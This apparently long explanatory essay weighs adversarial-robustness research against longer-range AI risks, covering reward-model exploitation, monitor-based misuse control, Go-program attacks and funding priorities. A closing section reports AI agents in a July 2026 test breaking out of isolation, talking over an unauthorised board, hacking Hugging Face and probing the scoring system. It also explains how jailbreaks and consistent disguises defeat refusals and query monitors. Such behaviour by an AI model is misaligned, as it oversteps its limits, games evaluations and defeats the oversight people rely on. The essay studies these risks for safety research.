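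The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology provides common terms for attacks and defences, but it is voluntary guidance. They find that three types of defence against adversarial examples have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Because all three have drawbacks, they advise organisations to decide which properties matter most for each use.

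## Does robustness research on images bear on risks from more capable AI?

Misreading a photograph can lead to fraud, bad advice or perhaps a road accident, but it doesn't make an AI system more powerful or harder to control. Researchers who connect adversarial examples with longer-term risks mostly treat them as a symptom of a deeper problem. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini shows a picture of a cat that a model labels "guacamole" with 99% confidence. He says this is not a real threat, because nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole, but that it points to something fundamental about machine-learning models.

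If he is right, models whose mistakes matter more will have the same weakness. Safety researchers worry in particular about models that check other AI systems and models that must refuse dangerous requests. More generally, they argue that robustness is worth studying because a system with great responsibility has to withstand rare events and deliberate attacks as well as ordinary conditions.

### When one AI system checks another

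Developers already use helper models to train and check their main systems. A common example is a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict which answers they would prefer. The developer then trains the main system to get high predicted ratings, which takes far less human work than rating every answer by hand.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, sees a danger in this arrangement. Its argument, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), has three premises:

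1. Most plans for making very capable AI systems safe rely on helpers of this kind.
2. The helpers will be possible to fool. To FAR.AI's knowledge, no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task has ever withstood a well-resourced attack.
3. The main system, or the process that trains it, will tend to find the helper's mistakes.

If all three are true, the main system could learn behaviour that people don't want while the helper keeps giving it good scores. The third premise doesn't require the main system to intend to deceive anyone. Training changes the main system to raise the helper's score, much as an attacker changes an image to raise a classifier's score for "ostrich". Either process can succeed by exploiting an error in the model that gives the score. For example, reward models have given high scores to gibberish.

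The risk is greatest when the main system trains directly on the helper's scores. It is lower when the helper only performs a final check, because the main system then cannot improve by trial and error.

In March 2023, FAR.AI gave a subjective estimate of a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy, 45% that someone would solve it afterwards, and 35% that nobody ever would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. One reason for hope was the history of cryptography. Attackers kept breaking new ciphers for decades, including the 1975 Data Encryption Standard in 1999, but that standard's successor, adopted in 2001, still seems secure.

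*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also discusses objections to its own argument, including that image tests may be stricter than necessary because they count every mistake equally. In the post's example, a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 for circling the block after seeing certain stickers, and −10 for crashing. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but the flaw does not reward crashing. A helper that makes only minor mistakes may therefore be safe enough.

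### Would more human feedback be enough?

In the discussion of the post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed the importance of the second premise. He argued that a reward model only has to be right about the kinds of answers that the main system currently gives. If training starts to exploit a mistake in the reward model, the resulting answers will appear among those that people rate, and their ratings will correct it. On this view, poor robustness mostly means that developers need more human feedback. People must still be able to recognise a bad answer, but Greenblatt considers that a different problem.

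Adam Gleave of FAR.AI agreed up to a point but thought the extra feedback might grow exponentially. Suppose a reward model overrates answers with a certain flaw, and the flaw can appear with or without each of ten superficial features. The bad answer then has 1,024 versions. A reward model that generalises well might need only about ten corrections, but one that learns only about the exact version someone rated would need 1,024. With 20 features, the numbers are 20 and about a million. Gleave pointed out that if so much feedback were needed, the developer might as well train the main system directly on people's ratings.

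Greenblatt replied that training with human feedback is commercially popular and that larger models seem to need less feedback. Gleave agreed that the method works well now but expected trouble when developers want a system to do much better than people, because they would have to keep training it after they could no longer collect enough fresh ratings. They were disagreeing about forecasts, since neither had measured how the need for feedback grows.

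Gleave also doubts that anyone will solve robustness, and is more interested in designs that can tolerate vulnerable helpers. A developer could keep the helpers separate from the main system and use several different kinds. The developer could also return the main system to an earlier version whenever people correct a helper, then resume training. A helper could then make a mistake once without permanently affecting the main system. If such designs work, this risk depends much less on whether robustness research succeeds.

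### Preventing misuse without a robust model

The other argument concerns deliberate misuse. A future model might be able to help someone build a biological weapon or commit cybercrime on a very large scale. Its developer would train it to refuse, but jailbreaks can get past refusals, and the history of image defences suggests that this will be hard to fix. More robust models would therefore reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

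Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* began as a reply to Aidan O'Gara, who had argued for robustness research on these grounds. Greenblatt wrote most of it when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. They accept that robust models would make misuse easier to prevent, but argue that a company can manage the risk without that robustness if it runs the model on its own servers.

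For the most dangerous subjects, the company would remove the relevant knowledge from the ordinary model and offer it only in a separate one, whose users would have to prove their identity. Several automated monitors would check the queries and answers, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone caught attempting misuse and report serious cases to the police.

The monitors could miss most harmful queries and still catch nearly everyone, as long as a harmful project takes many queries. In Redwood Research's example, it takes 100, and the monitors catch each one with a probability of only 5%. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching the user at least once is

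$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

The chance of catching an attacker depends heavily on how many queries the attack requires. If ten good answers were enough, the chance would be only 40%. The number of would-be attackers matters too. If 200 people each made 100 queries, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one escaped detection. Redwood Research therefore proposes that the company improve its monitoring or shut down the service if more than three investigations are open at once.

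The weakest assumption is that each query has an independent chance of being caught. Someone who finds a disguise that gets past the monitors every time can make 100 queries as safely as one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that their plan would then fail. They hope that using several kinds of monitor and banning people quickly would leave little opportunity to find such a disguise. But attackers could first practise on public models, as they do in transfer attacks on image recognition. Redwood Research would have a test team try this before the company released the model.

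They think cybercrime requires less reliable detection because the danger comes mainly from cheaper labour for large numbers of attacks. They suggest that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require limiting harmful queries to 100,000.

Account checks can't prevent misuse of a model whose weights anyone can download. Training the model to refuse more robustly doesn't help much either, because users can retrain it. The argument from misuse is therefore strongest if the most dangerous models stay on company servers, where companies can also monitor and ban users. Robustness would add useful protection there, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris make a good case that it doesn't have to be the only protection.

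### Go programs that play brilliantly and lose to weak opponents

Both arguments would be less worrying if more capable models were harder to fool. The clearest counterexample comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it learned by playing against itself and looks ahead before each move.

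Researchers trained opponents in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponents could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. The first one they found got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and this opponent lost all 1,000 games.

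When researchers repeated the attack against the corrected program, the new opponent used a different method. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and even amateurs could beat the attacking program.

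KataGo lost less often when it searched more positions per move, but it still lost most games. Against the original program, the attack won 97.3% of games at 4,096 positions per move and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

Two other superhuman programs had the same weakness as KataGo. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A strong Go player on the research team learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, a huge advantage.

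### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained their opponent further and it beat KataGo again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two more ambitious defenses. In the first, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the problem.

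| Program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same repair, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same repair, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker from training | 65,536 | 42% |
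| | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

*Results from Wang, Gleave and colleagues (first two rows) and Tseng and colleagues (the rest).*

The repaired programs learned to beat the attackers they had trained against but not slightly different ones. People found the variants about equally easy to defend against. In the gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That attack took 6% as much computation as training the program it beat, and the new cyclic attacker took less than 5%.

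These results support Gleave's worry that each correction may generalise poorly. In one respect they are stronger evidence than the image results, because image classifiers may have to give up some accuracy to become robust. Go programs have no such basic trade-off, since playing well means beating every opponent.

The repairs did make attacks harder. The new cyclic attacker almost always lost once the defended program searched 4,096 positions. The researchers also attacked fixed programs that they could query without limit, an advantage that a real attacker might not have. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to handle strange strategies. If so, systems trained in other ways might not have it. They also think it may be possible to defend a Go program fully by training it against enough different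 attacks. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence, so faster ways to find attacks could help defenders too.

### Does robustness improve with general capability?

One superhuman program shows that capability does not guarantee robustness, but not how the two are related across many models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how models' capability relates to their scores on a wide range of safety tests. If scores on a test rise whenever models become more capable, a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Research on the property the test measures also adds less, because that property would have improved anyway.

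For language models, they started with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per capability test. They rescaled each column to have an average of zero and a variance of one, then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most (the first principal component). If $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on test $j$ and $v_j$ is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

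$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Among chat models, this capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% if two rankings are the same and around zero if they are unrelated. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates about as strongly with the capability score doesn't measure anything clearly different. The researchers called a correlation below 40% low. MT-Bench, a test of conversation that developers often treat as a measure of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with the capability score.

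For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues measured capability by ImageNet accuracy and compared it with robustness in 63 adversarially trained models. Across language and vision, they concluded that performance on fixed sets of adversarial inputs closely tracks capability, while resistance to attacks computed for the particular model tracks it much less. That makes sense, because a fixed set is just another difficult test, while a new attack is computed to exploit whatever mistakes the new model still makes.

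This supports treating robustness as a separate research goal. However, a comparison of hardened classifiers can't show whether ordinary progress would make an unhardened one robust. The ordinary ResNet-50 in RobustBench, for example, classifies most clean images correctly but has zero robust accuracy. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good.

Larger models benefit from adversarial training, though Bartoldson and colleagues predict slow gains on images. FAR.AI argues in its post that the relative rates at which robustness and capability improve matter most. If robustness improves more slowly than capability as models grow, the gap between what a system can do and what it can do reliably under attack will widen. Newer models are not always harder to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to jailbreaks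 improved from one release to the next and then fell below its earlier level.

### From images to language models

The most useful lesson for language-model researchers in the image literature is how to test a defence. Testing against a fixed list of old jailbreaks is no more convincing than testing an image defence against a standard attack, because a real attacker will adapt. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also gives a reason to measure robustness even where no attacker is likely. A classifier can be more accurate than people on ordinary images but, when attacked, less accurate than even the least informed person, so tests of average performance miss an important difference between machines and people.

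The record of failed defences is also relevant. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Carlini compares it with attempts to align language models. It is easy to make a model refuse an obviously terrible request, but there are countless ways to rephrase it. Image researchers had a much simpler goal, which was for a classifier to keep the original label even when the image was altered. They could find failures easily, yet they struggled to build effective defences.

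Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the problem of adversarial images, which researchers still haven't solved.

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | The model gives a wrong label | The model gives an answer that someone judges harmful |
| Limits on the attacker | Often 8/255 per colour value | Usually none, and some attackers may retrain the model |
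| Search for an attack | Follow the gradient to the pixels | Choose among discrete words, where gradients help less |
| Cost of a defence | Accuracy on a fixed test set | Usefulness in an open-ended range of tasks |
| Repeating a test | Often possible with public weights | Difficult if a company changes the model without notice |

*Based on Rando and colleagues.*

The most important difference is that jailbreaks have no set limit on how far the attacker can change the input. In image research, a limit such as 8/255 per pixel is artificial, but it lets researchers compare defences and prove that a classifier's output will not change within that limit. No such limit makes sense for jailbreaks, because a model should never give dangerous help, whatever the prompt looks like. The methods used to certify image classifiers therefore have no obvious counterpart for jailbreaks, and adversarial training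 can cover only the kinds of prompts that developers think to include.

It can be hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded. If a model repeats a harmful sentence at a user's request, the answer contains harmful text but reveals no new weakness. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. A defence can also score well by using a filter similar to the judge, even if it doesn't stop the attacks that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score, although it would be useless.

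In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that human experts still found better attacks on language models than automated search did. Without strong automated attacks, developers can't easily test or train against the worst case. This may be changing now that AI agents can devise attack algorithms, although *Claudini* compared the agents' algorithms only with other algorithms, not with human experts.

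The record of robustness research on images is good evidence that researchers will find it hard to make language models refuse every harmful request. It is weaker evidence about how much damage will follow, because companies can monitor accounts and limit access, and because some failures matter much more than others. Preventing a few well-defined harms is also easier than the general task that Rando and colleagues describe, but it may still be hard. FAR.AI's post cites 2022 work by Ziegler and colleagues, who found that attackers could still exploit language models after substantial adversarial training.

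## How should attention be divided between present failures and longer-range risks?

People disagree about which risks should come first when money, researchers' time and political attention are limited, though hardly anyone wants all work on either kind to stop. Most compare human extinction with biased decisions, surveillance or disinformation, and adversarial images rarely come up, so a reader who accepts one side's argument still has to work out what it implies for image recognition.

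### Present harms first

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is most concerned in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* that people will give AI systems too much autonomy without understanding their limitations and vulnerabilities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which she called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said it takes attention away from more important matters.

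Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in a 2023 essay in *Noema* magazine that documented harms should come first, because forecasts about AI become much less reliable the further ahead they extend. Governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can't study every risk at once, so they say society has to choose, as it does when it spends far more on clean energy than on deflecting asteroids. They accept some research on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction, but don't think that risk belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

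They also expect people to have time to react. To do without humans, an AI system would need a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories. To kill large numbers of people, it would need control of weapons. Each step toward either is a checkpoint where people could intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a system far more capable than people might get past the later checkpoints by manipulating people or making money on financial markets. If so, the dependable checkpoints come before anyone builds such a system, and recognising them requires some research on longer-range risks.

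In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit. They take long-term risks seriously but reject ranking all risks by probability times damage. Under that method, a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh any violation of the rights of people alive today. They would focus on who is accountable for systems already in use.

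These arguments support work on image robustness less than one might expect, because they favour documented harms and optimised perturbations have caused few of those. Some of the harm comes from recognition that works. Richards and colleagues list face recognition that tracks people and limits their freedom. A more robust system would make this worse, because people could no longer evade it with altered photographs or patterned clothing. Mitchell's concern applies more directly to assistants that give advice about pictures, since users rely on the answer and can't see the attack.

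### Longer-range risks first

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed it, agreeing that reducing this risk should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". The statement contains no argument, but people who defend it usually point to the scale and irreversibility of extinction.

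One argument for attending to longer-range risks is their scale. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be 80 million lives. Many specialists put the chance higher. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction.

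Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Müller and Spielkamp object to calculations that include virtually infinite future generations, but the argument doesn't depend on infinities because the 80 million people in the example are all alive now. Their stronger objection is that the probability is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, unlike the frequency of car accidents.

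Decisions about spending are even more uncertain because they depend on how much the money would change the probability. A grant that lowered the probability by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, while one that lowered it by one in a trillion would save less than a hundredth of a life. Nobody can measure which of these is closer to the effect of a particular research project.

A separate argument for acting early is that some harms can't be reversed. If an assistant mistakes a dangerous medicine for a safe one, its developer can withdraw the model, compensate the people harmed and improve the next version. Research on image defences has depended on this kind of trial and error, which would be impossible after human extinction.

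Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, argues that there is a real danger of machines taking control from humans. He thinks that people can build machines far better than themselves at the skills needed to do this, that they may build them fairly soon, and that such a machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless its developers prevent it. Any of these claims could be wrong, but Häggström argues that the uncertainty does not justify assuming that such machines are decades away. He also finds that people worried about this danger rarely ask others to stop working on present harms. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, considers the replacement of humans by a smarter digital intelligence the more serious threat, but also wants people to confront bias and discrimination urgently.

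On this view, image robustness deserves priority only to the extent that it helps with more capable systems, and that connection is plausible but uncertain.

### Work that serves both

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, a Future of Life Institute post, Krakovna (2018) found little competition between the two efforts for money, because donors who cared about advanced AI were unlikely to fund work that applied only to current systems. She also found little competition for researchers, because people with different motives tended to choose different problems. The efforts did compete for media attention, and she would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence altogether. She named adversarial examples and interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as problems that matter for both current and future systems.

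Her evidence dates from 2018, when the field of advanced AI safety was so small that it drew a negligible number of researchers from other topics. The field has grown a great deal since. Her point about adversarial examples also doesn't settle which experiments to run. A researcher who wants to protect today's cars would test stickers on real signs, while one worried about advanced AI might study how a model can withstand another model that searches for its mistakes.

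Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also stressed that the two sets of concerns are continuous in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), arguing that the labels merge four separate questions: how capable the AI systems are, when the effects will occur, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. The separation matters because existing technology could cause extreme harm. In an example from Richards and colleagues, a flawed and not very intelligent system in charge of nuclear weapons could kill millions. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly suggests ways today's AI could affect existential risks from other sources.

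In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend ordinary risk management. A chemical company can prevent spills this year while also preparing for changes that threaten its whole business. Similarly, a society can rate each AI risk by likelihood and impact and respond in proportion. They tentatively rate runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias as extremely high likelihood and lower impact. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also suggests that people can care about both kinds of risk.

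This advice is sensible, but it doesn't determine how to divide a budget, because a proportionate response depends on how likely the risk is, and the two sides disagree about that. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some critics would refuse to fill in the chart because they see the choice of which risks to discuss as political.

### Does one concern crowd out the other?

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect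 the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, it rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Participants in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

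This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey participant can rate every risk highly, but a funder who spends more on one risk has less to spend on the others.

For institutions, the evidence is mostly indirect. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs exist. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Häggström cites an analysis suggesting that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after extinction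 became a major news topic. But ChatGPT had raised interest in almost everything about AI, so AI ethics might have gained as much or more without the talk of extinction.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that warnings about extinction hold the public's attention. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. Several of them work for campaign or policy groups and so have a practical interest in which messages are effective. If they are right, even a campaigner who cares mainly about extinction has a reason to talk about present harms.

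None of these researchers measured competition for attention in image robustness, where it could be more direct because the same specialists can study either image classifiers or language models. The lack of new models in RobustBench since 2024 is consistent with these specialists moving to language models. But much language-model research also concerns present problems, so such a move wouldn't show that longer-range risks had drawn them away.

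### Where the papers and the money go

Adversarial machine learning is a large field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology counted 11,000 papers, about 60 a week, although these include attacks on text models and training data as well as images.

Adversarial attacks look like a much smaller topic in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. They were the third least common of the review's eight types of risk. Noise and unusual data were the most common. The least common was undesirable behaviour by AI systems, which included the papers that directly discuss existential risk. Longer-range risks therefore hadn't displaced research on attacks in this sample.

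The two counts differ mainly because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out papers that didn't clearly state a need for safe AI as their motivation. A paper that only reports a stronger attack on ImageNet might not qualify. They also searched for words beginning with "robust", which probably brought in many papers on noisy data. The search ended in November 2023 and mostly excluded preprints and online forums, where much of the discussion of longer-range risks takes place.

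In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which research would do the most good. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas. They rated an area's importance by how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. They rated its tractability by whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The survey team multiplied each area's two average ratings and ranked the 76 areas with enough ratings by the product.

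| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 4 | Monitoring language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| 65 | Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |

*Results from O'Brien and colleagues. Descriptions of the areas are shortened.*

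The low rank of adversarial robustness is based on only four people's ratings. One more point from one of them on both questions would have raised it to 56th. The first-place area also had only three or four ratings, while nine people rated agent monitoring. The survey focused on language models, and a separate item on robustness in vision systems received too few ratings to rank. The definition of importance, with its $10 billion threshold, also puts image attacks at a disadvantage. Even the $77 million tax fraud in Shanghai, which didn't involve a perturbation, was less than 1% of that amount.

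Grant funding has shifted toward language models in a similar way. In 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, supported several university groups working on adversarial robustness, including Mądry's at MIT. O'Brien and colleagues describe two of its later programmes, a $25 million programme for testing language-model agents on realistic tasks and a $40 million call for proposals across 21 areas of safety research. Müller and Spielkamp put its total spending on AI safety research at $336 million, citing a 2023 forum post, and consider the resources behind this agenda outsized.

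DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the subject for a more immediate reason, which was to protect systems from adversarial attacks. It announced its programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, in 2019. Intel, which led one team with Georgia Tech, described its part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar project that would begin with recognising objects in images and video. Robustness research has therefore attracted money for both reasons, as one would expect from Krakovna's argument.

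### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Funders who compare very different problems often multiply three factors:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}.$$

How to divide attention depends on each problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose two problems differ only in neglectedness. Each causes $1 billion of damage, and doubling the resources for either would prevent 10% of that damage, but one field already spends $100 million and the other $5 million. Another $1 million increases resources by 1% in the first field and by 20% in the second. If progress is proportional to the percentage increase, the extra money prevents about $1 million of damage in the first field and $20 million in the second.

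The most disputed factor in prioritizing image robustness is the scale of the harm. People who put present harms first would look at the assistants, cars and identity checks already in use, where no severe damage from perturbations has yet been recorded. Those more concerned with longer-range risks consider such damage small compared with a global catastrophe, unless the same weakness could help cause one. Krakovna would count reductions in both present harm and longer-range risk as benefits.

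On the available evidence, adversarial vulnerability is hard to fix, because robust accuracy has risen slowly and further gains will probably take far more computation. But this doesn't automatically favour longer-range work. Häggström concedes that nobody has a convincing plan for making very capable AI share human values, and Richards and colleagues doubt that speculation about future systems leads to concrete safeguards.

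The field as a whole isn't neglected, and another slightly stronger attack on CIFAR-10 adds little to the thousands of existing papers. But some questions within it are still neglected. Researchers have tested few commercial cars, rarely measure what an attack costs, and know little about how often people receive altered pictures. A funder who rejected the entire field because of its size would miss these questions.

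People who see no conflict mainly dispute the assumption that a dollar for one problem is a dollar less for the other. That may be true for a donor with a fixed budget, but not for society as a whole, because different donors would never have funded the same things.

### A researcher, a funder and a regulator

A researcher choosing a topic has to consider their own skills. Someone with ten years of experience in computer vision may do more good by testing deployed image systems than by starting again in biosecurity, even if biosecurity is more important. A student who hasn't specialised yet may do more good in biosecurity. Researchers can also change topics later, and methods from this work, such as adaptive attacks, are useful for testing language models too.

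A funder awarding a new grant has to compare the projects it could fund next, not the average value of two fields. If a thousand groups already study a problem, the best remaining proposal may be weak, but it may also be the first proper test of a widely used product. O'Brien and colleagues asked about another $10 million, so their results are more relevant to this decision than to the other two, and are a poor guide to enforcing existing law.

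A regulator usually has a legal duty to enforce the rules. If a face-recognition system breaks a binding cybersecurity requirement, the authority can't excuse the company on the grounds that human extinction would be worse. It can choose which cases to investigate first, but only within its remit. The argument by Richards and colleagues that governments can pass only a limited number of laws applies to legislatures. Even a legislature that addresses one kind of risk first can soon act on the other. California passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most capable models in 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed an earlier bill.

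### What changed in 2026

Both sides formed their arguments when loss of human control was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 700 joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked.

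Anyone who puts documented harms first now has to include this incident. It makes agents that exceed their instructions a present problem as well as a longer-range one. It doesn't show that extinction is likely, and better security might have prevented it, much as Richards and colleagues would expect of a flawed system. In 2024, Häggström had already proposed dropping the label "long-term" because many experts expected the decisive advances within a few years.

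Monitoring and containing AI agents has become more urgent, and may attract researchers and money that could have gone to making image classifiers robust. But many agents read screenshots, so an altered picture that once produced only a wrong label could now lead an agent to buy something or run a command.

The timing of further advances is still in dispute. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommended dealing with more urgent harms first because general intelligence seemed remote. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That claim is out of date. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, based on ratings by Anthropic's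 own models. In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Amodei has unusually good access to the evidence, but he also runs one of the companies whose progress he describes.

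*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, in 2047. The experts answered in April and May, before the Hugging Face attack. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

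The two views are closer than their dates suggest. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could cause serious harm long before it met that standard, as the agents in July showed. Even a date of 2050 doesn't clearly justify waiting. Researchers have worked on adversarial images since 2013 without fully solving the problem, and if controlling very capable AI proves as difficult, 24 years may not be long enough.
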